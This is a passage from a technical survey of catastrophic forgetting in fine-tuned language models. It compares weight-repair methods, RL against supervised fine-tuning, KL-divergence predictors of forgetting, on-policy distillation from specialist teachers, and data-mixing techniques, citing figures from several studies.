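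In both cases, removing the strongest single pattern from the change to each weight matrix brought back most of the facts that the collapse had hidden. Removing a random pattern of the same size did nothing. The removed patterns could hold only a small fraction of the information in the recovered facts, so most of those facts must still have been in the fine-tuned weights. The slow decline remained, which suggests that longer training does some lasting damage. These experiments cover only factual recall in small models, and skills such as coding might behave differently.

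### Averaging the tuned weights with the original ones

Several methods try to repair a model after fine-tuning by undoing some of the changes to its weights. If $W_{base}$ stands for the weights before fine-tuning and $W_{ft}$ for the weights afterwards, the change is $\Delta = W_{ft} - W_{base}$. The simplest repair is to average the old and new weights, which Harmon and colleagues found did not reliably reduce forgetting. Averaging amounts to keeping the same fraction, λ, of every change:

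$$W^{*} = W_{base} + \lambda\Delta$$

If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.10 to 0.14, setting λ to 0.5 moves it back to 0.12.

These repairs test whether an ability survived less well than a new prompt does, because they restore some of the weights' original values. Setting λ to zero brings back every lost ability, including any that fine-tuning had erased completely, but removes the new skill. If a repair raises general scores back up while performance on the task stays high, the damage was separable from the new skill and not necessary for learning the task.

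### Choosing which changes to undo

Averaging treats every change alike. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, instead give each changed weight a score and reset those with low scores to their original values. They call the method FAPM. The score is

$$S = |\Delta| - \overline{|W_{base}|}\;\frac{|\Delta|}{|W_{base}|}$$

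where the bar means the average over the matrix. The first term favours large changes, which are more likely to matter for the new task. The second penalises changes that are large relative to the original weight, which Huang and colleagues associate with forgetting.

Suppose the average size of the weights in a matrix is 0.02. A change of 0.001 to a weight of 0.08 scores 0.00075, but a change of 0.002 to a weight of 0.01 scores −0.002. FAPM would undo the second change before the first, although it was twice as large. The method undoes changes to weights that started out smaller than average first, because those changes have negative scores.

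In Huang and colleagues' main comparison, fine-tuning Llama 3 8B cut its average score on tests of knowledge, Chinese, maths and coding from 62% to between 12% and 17% for four of the five tasks. FAPM then raised the score to at least 60%. Across all eight tasks they tried, the repaired models averaged 61.1% on the general tests, compared with 61.3% for the original model. They averaged 81.4% on the new tasks, compared with 81.6% before the repair.

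Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, look for patterns across a whole weight matrix instead of scoring weights individually. Their method, DG-Hard, uses singular value decomposition, which writes the change to a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength $s_i$:

$$\Delta = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are lists of numbers that define each pattern. Abro and Tahir assume that learning the task produces a few strong patterns, and that random variation between batches of training data produces many weak ones. DG-Hard keeps only the patterns stronger than a threshold, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median strength.

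They fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, separately on seven tasks and tested each resulting model on nine other benchmarks. Scores fell by at least 3 points in 30 of the 126 comparisons and rose by at least 3 points in 55. The table shows how much of the damage each repair reversed, how much of the improvement on other benchmarks (backward transfer) it kept, and how the repaired model's score on the fine-tuning task compared with the fine-tuned model's.

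| Repair | Damage reversed | Backward transfer kept | Task score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| Averaging | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |
| FAPM | 86.9% | −6.2% | 77.8% |

In the most extreme case, fine-tuning on medical questions cut Qwen3.5-4B's score on school maths problems from 93.0% to 1.1%. DG-Hard reversed 88% of this loss, which implies a score of about 82%, and averaging reversed 92%, which implies about 86%. Neither method used any maths problems, so learning to answer medical questions had not required the model to lose its maths ability.

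The "task score kept" column makes the repairs look better than they are, because it includes what the model could already do before fine-tuning. In Huang and colleagues' study, Llama 3 8B scored 91.3% on one question-answering task before fine-tuning and 96.6% afterwards, so undoing all of the fine-tuning would have kept 95% of the final score but none of the gain.

FAPM did much worse here than in its developers' own tests. The models were different, and Abro and Tahir undid 90% of the changes, which may have been a poor choice. When Huang and colleagues undid 90% of the changes in a model fine-tuned with LoRA, which learns only a small addition to the weights, its reading comprehension score fell from 64.8% to 45.6%. Undoing 3% lowered the score by less than half a point. Averaging was also inconsistent. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, it raised the average general score only from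 12.4% to 12.6%.

DG-Hard's results also seem to conflict with those of Palit and colleagues, who recovered old facts by removing the strongest pattern in each matrix. DG-Hard keeps the strongest patterns and removes the rest. Both sets of patterns may contribute to forgetting, in proportions that depend on the training data. Abro and Tahir's results do not establish that the weak patterns caused most of the damage, because averaging, which weakens all patterns equally, reversed nearly as much of it as DG-Hard. DG-Hard's clearer advantage over averaging is that it kept more of the backward transfer. Applying DG-Hard and Palit and colleagues' edit to the same models would help settle the disagreement.

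### Recovering an ability or teaching it again

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, undo none of the changes. They leave the fine-tuned model as it is and attach a small network that adjusts its final internal state, *h*:

$$h_{repaired} = h + \lambda(x)\,h_{side}$$

Here $h_{side}$ is the correction, and λ(*x*) is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt. The gate should be near 1 for general prompts and near 0 for prompts from the specialised task, so that the model handles that task as before. A second network generates the correction for each new model, based on how fine-tuning has changed that model's internal activity on 150 general prompts.

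Tang, Wang and colleagues tested this on six models fine-tuned to classify contract clauses, recognise requests to a voice assistant or answer questions about a passage. After fine-tuning, the models' average general score was about 82% of the original models' score. The repair raised it to 93.4% and kept 99.5% of the average score on the specialised tasks.

But HyperRepair learns its corrections from labelled general examples, mostly from the training sets of the benchmarks it is tested on, so some of the improvement is probably new learning. The original Qwen2.5-7B model scored 51.4% on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, and 53.8% after fine-tuning on contract clauses. It had lost nothing on this test, yet HyperRepair raised the score to 65.4%. Attaching the same kind of network to the original model would show how much of the gain comes from new learning. If the original improved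 just as much, the repair would be adding ability instead of recovering it.

The same contract model's coding score recovered only partly. Fine-tuning cut the share of programming problems it solved from 56.1% to 22.0%. HyperRepair and FAPM, which uses no general examples, each raised it to 34.8%. Fine-tuning may have erased the ability behind the remaining 21-point loss, or that ability may survive in a form neither method can restore.

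## Why does training on a model's own outputs cause less forgetting?

In most direct comparisons, reinforcement learning (RL) on a model's own answers causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers from elsewhere. The most likely reason is that the model was already fairly likely to produce its own answers, so learning from them changes its behaviour less. But SFT with well-chosen settings can cause almost as little forgetting, and RL can cause substantial forgetting when a model learns several unfamiliar tasks one after another.

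### RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately to solve maths problems, answer chemistry questions and choose the right software tool for a request. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in a simulator.

For SFT, stronger models wrote many of the example answers. DeepSeek R1 solved the maths problems, and GPT-4o answered the chemistry questions. For RL on the language tasks, the model being trained wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each answer received a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if not. The RL method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt.

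The researchers then tested the language models on knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, coding and instruction following, and tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers. RL improved performance on the new task while scores on the old ones hardly changed. SFT models that did equally well on the new task lost more of their old abilities. The difference was largest in maths, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp fall in scores on the old tasks. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

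Shenfeld and colleagues call their explanation "RL's Razor". A new task usually has many good solutions, and RL tends to find one close to what the model did before.

### Does distance from the original model predict forgetting?

"Close" here refers to KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For two distributions *P* and *Q* over the same answers, it is

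$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The result is in units called nats and is zero if the distributions are identical. The order matters because KL(*P*‖*Q*) and KL(*Q*‖*P*) usually differ.

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that the amount of forgetting depends on one such distance, whatever the training method:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[KL(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\right]$$

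Here π₀ is the original model, π is the fine-tuned one, and the average is over prompts *x* from the new task τ. If this is right, a developer training a model to translate could use translation prompts alone to estimate the damage to its coding or conversation.

Testing the idea takes hundreds of training runs, so the researchers did most of the work on a small image classifier. The classifier first learned to recognise items of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and checked how well it still recognised clothing. RL rewarded any correct label, while SFT used arbitrary fixed labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one.

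Results from both methods fell on the same curve. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, more than any alternative the researchers tried.

| Change measured in the small classifier | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀‖π), on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π₀), on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (another distance between distributions) | 0.80 |
| Weights, counting the most important ones more | 0.58 |
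| Internal activity | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weights, total absolute change | 0.34 |

Other researchers had suggested that RL forgets less because it changes only a few weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced these sparse changes to bfloat16, a number format so coarse that small updates leave weights unchanged. With a more precise format, RL changed weights throughout the network and performed just as well.

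Another experiment with the small classifier gives stronger evidence than a correlation can that a large KL causes forgetting. For each image, the researchers calculated which mix of correct labels would stay closest to the original model's predictions. SFT on this "oracle" mix caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on labels from an RL-trained model also matched that model. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on which answers a model learns to give than on whether it learns them through SFT or RL.

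The evidence is weaker for language models, where the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation and the researchers had no oracle to test. They also say they don't know why a large shift on the new task would damage old abilities.

### Why RL moves the model less

Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and makes wrong answers less likely. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions.

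| Source of answers | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO, a form of preference optimisation, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The reduction in forgetting therefore came from using the model's own answers, at least on this one task.

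Suppose, for example, that a model is asked to translate "Die Sitzung findet am 3. Mai 2027 statt" and write the date as MM/DD/YYYY. The original model has four possible answers, two of them correct.

| Translation | Correct? | Original model | After reweighting | After SFT on the last answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting takes place on 3 May 2027 | No | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| The meeting takes place on 05/03/2027 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.857 | 0 |
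| The meeting takes place on 03/05/2027 | No | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| The meeting will be held on 05/03/2027 | Yes | 0.05 | 0.143 | 1 |

Reweighting drops the wrong answers and scales up the correct ones, which keeps "takes place" six times as likely as "will be held". The distance from the original model, KL(π‖π₀), is then

$$0.857\,\ln\frac{0.857}{0.30} + 0.143\,\ln\frac{0.143}{0.05} = 1.05 \text{ nats}$$

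Always giving the last answer moves the model by ln(1/0.05), or 3.00 nats. Both models are now right every time, but SFT moved its model almost three times as far because it also removed the correct wording "takes place".

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a reward of 1 or 0 ends at the reweighted kind of solution. If *P*\* is the set of models that are always right and Π is the set that the network can represent, training converges to

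$$\pi^{\dagger} = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^{*} \cap \Pi} KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Among models that always answer correctly, RL finds the one closest to the starting model. The proof treats RL as repeatedly removing the wrong answers from the model's current distribution and rescaling the rest, and then fitting the model to the result.

The researchers say that real neural networks do not generally meet the conditions. Ordinary training also takes many small steps instead of completing each fit. If every answer in the example had its own adjustable score, small steps would raise the more likely correct answer faster, so the model would write "takes place" more than 85.7% of the time. But the distance could not exceed 1.20 nats, which is the distance if the model always wrote "takes place".

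The theorem is also about minimising KL(π‖π₀), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀‖π). KL(π₀‖π) is infinite for both trained models in the table, because each gives zero probability to answers the original model might write. If each model instead gave those answers a total probability of 1%, split in their original proportions, the distances would be 2.35 and 4.18 nats, which leaves the order unchanged. When a model can represent any mix of answers, reweighting minimises both KL(π‖π₀) and KL(π₀‖π). A real network might have to trade one off against the other, so the theorem supports the proposed law but does not prove it.

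Fresh answers also help once the model has learned the task. Suppose it writes "takes place" 80% of the time and "will be held" 20% of the time, and both earn the reward. Training on each answer makes its wording more likely. The rarer wording gets a bigger boost each time it appears, so on average the boosts cancel and the probabilities stay the same. If the training data contain only "will be held", every step makes that wording more likely, until the model almost never writes anything else.

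### Keeping old behaviours separate from new ones

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about RL in *Retaining by Doing* but explained it differently. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one of three tasks: following instructions, answering MMLU's knowledge questions, or solving Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They then tested the models on the other two tasks, as well as on harder maths and on safety. The training answers for SFT came from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B.

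Each cell in the table gives the change on the trained task, then the average change on the others, in points.

| Trained on | Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | +25.2, −27.8 | +18.4, −3.4 | +24.2, −5.6 | +17.0, −0.2 |
| MMLU | +11.1, −38.5 | +14.6, +0.2 | +9.4, −14.6 | +8.4, −0.2 |
| Countdown | +25.5, −36.4 | +60.4, +0.5 | +10.4, −29.2 | +29.2, +0.3 |

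SFT learned more from the instruction data, which could partly explain why it also caused more forgetting there. That cannot explain the Countdown results, where GRPO gained far more and lost nothing. SFT also made Llama worse at chat. Its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a chat test, fell from 41.6% to 11.6% after SFT on MMLU and to zero after SFT on Countdown. It was 41.2% after GRPO on MMLU and 42.0% after GRPO on Countdown.

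Chen and colleagues explain the difference by measuring how far each method's model is from an ideal model, π\*, rather than from the original model. SFT reduces KL(π\*‖π), which is large when the model gives little probability to an answer that the ideal model might give, so it should encourage the model to cover every good answer. RL reduces KL(π‖π\*), which is large when the model gives answers that the ideal model would not, so the model can concentrate on a few good answers and neglect others. This suggests that RL should cause more forgetting than SFT, but it caused less.

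To resolve the puzzle, the researchers simulated SFT and RL with bell curves. The ideal model had a large hump for old abilities and a small one for the new task. When the trained model had only one hump, it could learn the new task only by moving or stretching that hump away from the old abilities. By the time it had mostly learned the new task, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old hump under the SFT objective and 0.70 under the RL objective. RL caused slightly more forgetting, as expected from the simple argument.

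The result reversed when the model started with two humps. RL moved the smaller hump towards the new task and left the larger one almost unchanged. SFT stretched the smaller hump and then took probability from the larger one, which lost 0.12 of its overlap. Chen and colleagues think this case is more like a language model because a language model already has many separate behaviours. Training a chat model with RL to translate better might then change how it translates without affecting how it writes Python.

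A one-dimensional simulation is only an analogy for a language model. But it predicted that RL would also cause forgetting when the new task was further from anything the model already did, and some later results fit this prediction.

### How fresh do the answers need to be?

According to the theorem, the original model's own correct answers should be nearly ideal training data, because keeping only the correct ones reweights the model's answers as in the translation example. Chen and colleagues tried this with a method they call Self-SFT. They had the original model write five answers to each prompt, then trained it on the correct ones.

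After Self-SFT on MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B still lost an average of 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 after GRPO. Its KL divergence from the original model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. Self-SFT had moved the model far from the distribution that its training data came from, probably because it kept reinforcing the same few answers instead of the full range of correct ones.

Iterative-SFT, which trains the model on new answers it generates at the start of each pass through the data, matched or beat ordinary SFT on the trained task with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also caused much less forgetting than ordinary SFT. Developers may therefore get most of the reduction in forgetting without generating new answers at every step, which is the part of RL that takes the most compute.

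Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a Qwen vision-language model on seven question-answering tasks, one after another. By the end, accuracy had fallen an average of 10.4 points from each task's best with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, SFT lowered the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly to 48.3%.

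Lai and colleagues think the reason is that GRPO updates the model selectively. If all the model's answers to a question earn the same reward, none is better than average, so the question does not change the model. GRPO therefore skips questions that the model always or never gets right, while SFT trains on every question.

Skipping questions the model always or never gets right does not seem to be enough to explain the difference. 1–0 Reinforce does not skip the questions a model always gets right, yet it still caused little forgetting. Self-SFT skips the questions the model never gets right, because they produce no correct answers to train on, yet it caused severe forgetting. Selective updates may help, but the explanation based on fresh answers fits more of the evidence.

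The results also depended on the RL method. After training with ReMax, another RL method, the MMLU-Pro score fell to 35.4% when the model reasoned before answering. The comparison with SFT was also somewhat uneven. SFT's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was ten times RL's, and SFT learned more on some tasks. On questions about pathology images, SFT reached 62.2% and GRPO only 41.3%.

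Some RL systems add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but this is not the main reason they forget less. Shenfeld and colleagues used no such penalty, and Chen and colleagues found that removing it made little difference except when they trained Llama models on instructions. Lai and colleagues got almost the same average accuracy without it, although training became unstable and they had to restart it several times.

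### Problems with the KL law

Chen and colleagues tested the proposed law on their own models and found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation. GRPO had both a smaller KL divergence and less forgetting than SFT, as the law predicts, but the pattern was less regular among the SFT runs. After MMLU training, Llama 3.2 1B had a larger KL divergence with ordinary SFT than with Self-SFT (48.4 compared with 39.3) but less forgetting (28.9 points compared with 34.6).

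The law fits even less well across tasks. Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost 14.0 points after Self-SFT on MMLU, with a KL of only 3.0, but lost just 0.9 points after GRPO on Countdown, with a KL of 34.9. Differences in answer length could affect these KL totals, and the researchers estimated each from only 100 examples. The law may still be useful for comparing runs on the same task, but a single KL limit would not suit every task.

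The law can fail even on the same task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that an RL model kept its old abilities better than an SFT model despite having the larger KL.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the law measures KL on the wrong prompts. They prove that the fall in a model's average reward on an old task cannot exceed

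$$B\,\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,D}$$

where *B* is the range of possible rewards, *H* is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and *D* is the average KL per token on prompts from the *old* task. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of up to 200 tokens and a *D* of 0.0001, the fall could be at most 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

KL on the new task offers no such guarantee, because a model could translate exactly as before and still answer questions about Python differently. This may be why *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (Scholz, Thulke and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a KL penalty on translation prompts to SFT did little to prevent forgetting. A large KL on the new task can still be a useful warning sign, because training that changes one behaviour a lot often disturbs others.

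### When RL forgets

Luo and colleagues also tested RL on a harder sequence of tasks. They chose five recent sets of questions about images, including medical pictures, navigation and financial charts, on which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did poorly at first. The table shows the model's average accuracy on the tasks, measured right after it learned each one and again at the end of the sequence. The last column shows its average score on 11 general tests, on which the original model averaged 59.5.

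| Training | Just after each task | At the end | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO (a variant of GRPO) | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |

GRPO lost about 11 points on the five tasks and GSPO lost 14, which contradicts the claim that RL prevents forgetting. But SFT lost over 22 and also did the most damage to general ability, so the results are consistent with the claim that RL usually causes less forgetting.

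The unfamiliar tasks may explain why RL caused more forgetting here than in Lai and colleagues' experiments, which used older datasets that the model might have seen in pretraining. The results also match Chen and colleagues' simulation, in which RL caused forgetting when the new task was far from the model's existing behaviour.

*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes models that lost abilities they had gained earlier in the same RL run, even though the set of prompts never changed. Training again on earlier successful answers reduced the losses. In robot control, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that learning from the model's own actions prevented forgetting only when the model was large and pretrained and the training used LoRA instead of adjusting every weight.

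### How much of SFT's forgetting comes from its settings?

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to the case for RL. It argues that many comparisons used the SFT settings that scored best on the new task, and that settings with a slightly lower score would have prevented most of the forgetting.

Joshi and colleagues revisited the comparison in which Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting from SFT, Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU. With a lower learning rate and fewer examples per update, SFT gained as much on MMLU as GRPO, and more than it had with the original settings, while losing essentially nothing elsewhere. In a test of tool use with a Qwen 7B model, gentler settings kept 9.3 more points of general ability and scored only 1.03 points lower on the new task, a difference of one question out of 97.

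These results make it hard to argue that SFT causes forgetting simply because its answers don't come from the model itself. They are easier to reconcile with the idea that a model forgets less if it stays close to the original, since smaller updates can also keep it close. Shenfeld and colleagues tried many SFT settings, including several learning rates and batch sizes, and still found a gap. But they used a different model, and a wider search might have narrowed the gap.

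When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for Self-SFT, the model forgot less but also learned the new task less well. The right setting may therefore depend on the model and the data. RL's practical advantage could be that it works with a wider range of settings, although Joshi and colleagues mostly compared SFT with a distillation method rather than with RL.

The source of the example answers also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-14B, on solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Gemma forgot much more widely than Qwen3-14B, whose own answers were probably more like the examples. Qwen3-14B even beat the RL-trained models on one difficult science test. A developer who has to use SFT may therefore reduce forgetting by choosing example answers close to what the model would write itself.

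This variation helps explain why Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between SFT and RL among released models, which differed in all these ways. It also means that switching from SFT to RL does not by itself guarantee a more general model.

### Evidence from translation

Few of these experiments involve translation, where a sentence usually has many good translations and RL should be able to find one close to the original model's. Scholz and colleagues cite several comparisons in which RL often kept earlier abilities better than SFT, including a translation study by Su and colleagues (2026) on adding less widely used languages.

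*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) tested whether NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, got worse at French, Hindi and Russian after training on other languages. None of 39 tests of GRPO-trained models showed forgetting, and scores rose by an average of 0.34 points on chrF++, a variant of chrF. The only forgetting came from SFT on Belarusian, which lowered the Hindi score by 0.75 points.

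The difference is small, and both methods used LoRA, which, according to the study, helped protect the model's other languages. NLLB-200 is also not a chat assistant, so the experiment can't show whether RL would preserve a model's ability to write code or hold a conversation.

RL for translation also usually takes its reward from an automatic metric, and staying close to the original model's behaviour does not make that metric a more accurate measure of translation quality.

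### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation keeps RL's use of the model's own answers but replaces the reward with a teacher. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In the form that Joshi and colleagues give, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t KL\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)\right]$$

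Here π is the student, π_T is the teacher, *ŷ* is the student's answer, and *ŷ* with the subscript <*t* is the part of the answer before token *t*.

Suppose the student has written "The meeting" and gives "finds" a probability of 0.6 and "takes" 0.4. The teacher gives "finds" 0.1 and "takes" 0.9. This position adds 0.55 nats to the loss, and training makes "takes" more likely. RL would give one reward for the whole translation, with much less information about which word was wrong. Ordinary SFT would show the student a good translation, but not how to continue from its own mistakes.

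A strong teacher is not always available. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses the model as its own teacher by adding a worked example to the teacher's prompt. If a dataset contains a German sentence and a good translation, the teacher sees both and the student sees only the German. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the two stay similar. The method needs only one answer per prompt, while GRPO needs a group. It caused much less forgetting than SFT, but did not eliminate it.

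The same study also trained the student on answers that the teacher had written in advance. This worked better than ordinary SFT but worse than having the student write the answers, so the teacher's quality was not the only reason for the improvement. Joshi and colleagues later found that well-tuned SFT was highly competitive with self-distillation. Self-distillation was less sensitive to its settings, but it could also cause severe forgetting if the developer considered only performance on the new task.

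*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) combines the two approaches. After training models on programming problems, the researchers tested instruction following, chat and knowledge, and found that neither their method nor GRPO caused catastrophic forgetting. Their method balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO did.

### Combining several specialists in one model

On-policy distillation can also use several teachers. A developer trains a separate specialist for each kind of task, then has one student learn from all of them. The aim is a single general model that is nearly as good as each specialist in its own field. Lumen's developers instead used distillation from a general model to make a translator follow instructions better.

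*MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) explains why developers might prefer to train separate specialists and then combine them, rather than train one model on everything. RL on several subjects at once may produce conflicting updates, and if the subjects are trained one after another, the result can depend on their order. Training specialists separately avoids both problems until the last stage. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with seven specialist teachers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with two, one for reasoning and acting as an agent and the other for conversation, helpfulness and safety. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), DeepSeek and NVIDIA have also combined specialists in this way.

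In Motif 3, the student starts as a general model that has already been through SFT. It writes an answer to each prompt, and software sends the answer to the teacher that specialises in that subject, such as maths. The student learns only from the teachers' probabilities, with no other reward.

Specialist models are often weak outside their own field. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes five that specialize in image tasks, such as reading documents and operating software. Each was the best of the five in its own field but was outperformed in the others. The two strongest overall started from models trained on several fields, while the other three were trained only on their own.

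It is less clear how much of each specialist's skill the student keeps. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) tested the method with four specialists in reasoning tasks. The student quickly approached the specialists' average score and then stopped improving. An average can hide a large loss in one subject, so this result does not show that the student matched every specialist.

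Adding rewards for correct answers helped the student improve further. RL on all four tasks together, without teachers, averaged 47.7, compared with 44.7 for the specialists. Combining the rewards with guidance from the specialists reached 58.8. The study focused on weak teachers, so a student might find it harder to beat specialists that were already strong.

The method works less well if the student and teacher are too different. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) points out that a teacher's feedback becomes less reliable on answers unlike those it would write itself. *Branch and Consolidate* reduces this problem by averaging the specialists' weights and starting the student from the result, which brings the student closer to all of them.

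Distillation can also cause forgetting in subjects that have no specialist teacher. When training Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA used an earlier version of the student as the teacher for those subjects. A translation company could similarly use a translation specialist as the teacher for translation and the original chat model for everything else.

Requests that mix subjects would still be a problem. In MNN-Pocket, for example, each prompt has one label and therefore one teacher. If a user asks the model to translate a contract and then explain one of its clauses, the translation specialist may be a poor teacher for the explanation, and the chat model may be a poor teacher for the translation. The company would also need to test such requests.

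## Which training choices keep a specialised model general?

On-policy methods require a teacher model or a way to score answers, but many developers have only a file of example translations. These developers can still make supervised fine-tuning (SFT) much less damaging to general abilities by adding general examples, having the model write some of its own training text, or changing the learning rate. LoRA, a popular way to cut the cost of fine-tuning, protects general abilities less reliably than these changes do. A developer who has only a finished specialist and the model it came from can give the specialist's answer to the original model as a draft, without any further training.

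### Mixing in general data

Data mixing, or replay, puts general examples among the task's own, so that training also penalises damage to general abilities. If a share *p* of the examples is general, the average loss is

$$L_{mix} = (1-p)\,L_{task} + p\,L_{general}$$

Developers usually choose the share *p* by training with several values and comparing the results. It varies widely, from 30% of the SFT examples for TranslateGemma to 78% for Tower+.

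Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, looked for a formula that could replace some of this trial and error. They pretrained five small models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including emails, computer code and European Parliament proceedings. They also varied the amount of target text and the share of pretraining text mixed into it, which took 1,500 runs in total. Their formula predicts the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning:

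$$L_{pt} = L_{pt}^{0} + A\,\frac{D_{ft}^{\,\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

The first term on the right, $L_{pt}^{0}$, is the loss before fine-tuning, so everything after it is forgetting. Forgetting grows with $D_{ft}$, the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, because the model trains for longer before it stops improving. Models with more parameters, *N*, forget less. The factor 1 + *Bp* multiplies *N*, so adding pretraining text reduces forgetting as if the model were larger. *E* is a small increase in loss, about 0.05, that remains even when all the data is pretraining text, because fine-tuning restarts at a higher learning rate than pretraining ended with. *A*, *B*, *E*, α and β are constants fitted separately to each kind of text.

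For the European Parliament text, *A* is 1,043, *B* is 1,849, α is 0.74, β is 0.37 and *E* is 0.06. If the largest model trains on 30 million tokens of this text, the formula predicts that the loss will rise by about 0.17 with no pretraining text and 0.07 with 1%. For the smallest model, it predicts rises of about 1.5 and 0.2, respectively.

The added text had little effect on how well the models learned the target domain, and sometimes helped by reducing overfitting. It also took very little data. In one run, 1% came to about 600,000 tokens by the time the model reached its best score on the target text.

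But 1% may not be enough for a chat assistant. Bethune and colleagues measured only how well small base models predicted web text. A model could predict web text as well as before and still translate "Wie viele Tage hat der Mai?" instead of answering it. Protecting a model's ability to converse probably requires training it on example conversations, and companies rarely publish the ones they used.

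Public instruction data is an imperfect substitute. In *Boosting LLM Translation Skills without General Ability Loss via Rationale Distillation*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to translate between English and four other languages. Training on translations alone cut its win rate on the AlpacaEval chat test from 88.5% to 4.9%. Mixing in public instruction data prevented more than half of that loss, leaving the win rate at 50.6%, and the translations were just as good. Wu and colleagues blame the remaining loss on the quality of the public answers and on how much those answers differ from what Qwen would write.

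### Having the model write the missing data

A chat model's own writing can stand in for training data that its developer has not released. In RaDis (rationale distillation), the method that Wu and colleagues propose, the model sees a request to translate a sentence, followed by a good human translation, and continues the text. It usually writes an explanation. For "Die Sitzung findet am 3. Mai 2027 statt", it might explain that "findet" and "statt" are two parts of one verb meaning "takes place". The training example is then the human translation followed by this explanation. If *x* is the request, *y* the translation and *r* the explanation, the loss is

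$$L = -\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(r \mid x, y)$$

The first term trains the model to translate, and the second trains it to keep writing the kind of text it already wrote, including facts, definitions and ordinary prose.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last column is the share of its original score that the model kept, averaged over five tests of chat, safety and maths.

| Training data | COMET, from English | COMET, into English | Chat (AlpacaEval) | School maths | General ability kept |
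|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 82.9 | 80.9 | 88.5 | 87.7 | 100% |
| Human translations only | 85.3 | 83.5 | 4.9 | 28.4 | 24% |
| With public instruction data | 85.6 | 83.9 | 50.6 | 72.1 | 71% |
| With the model's own translations | 84.0 | 80.9 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 97% |
| Human translations reworded by the model | 85.4 | 81.5 | 67.7 | 83.1 | 82% |
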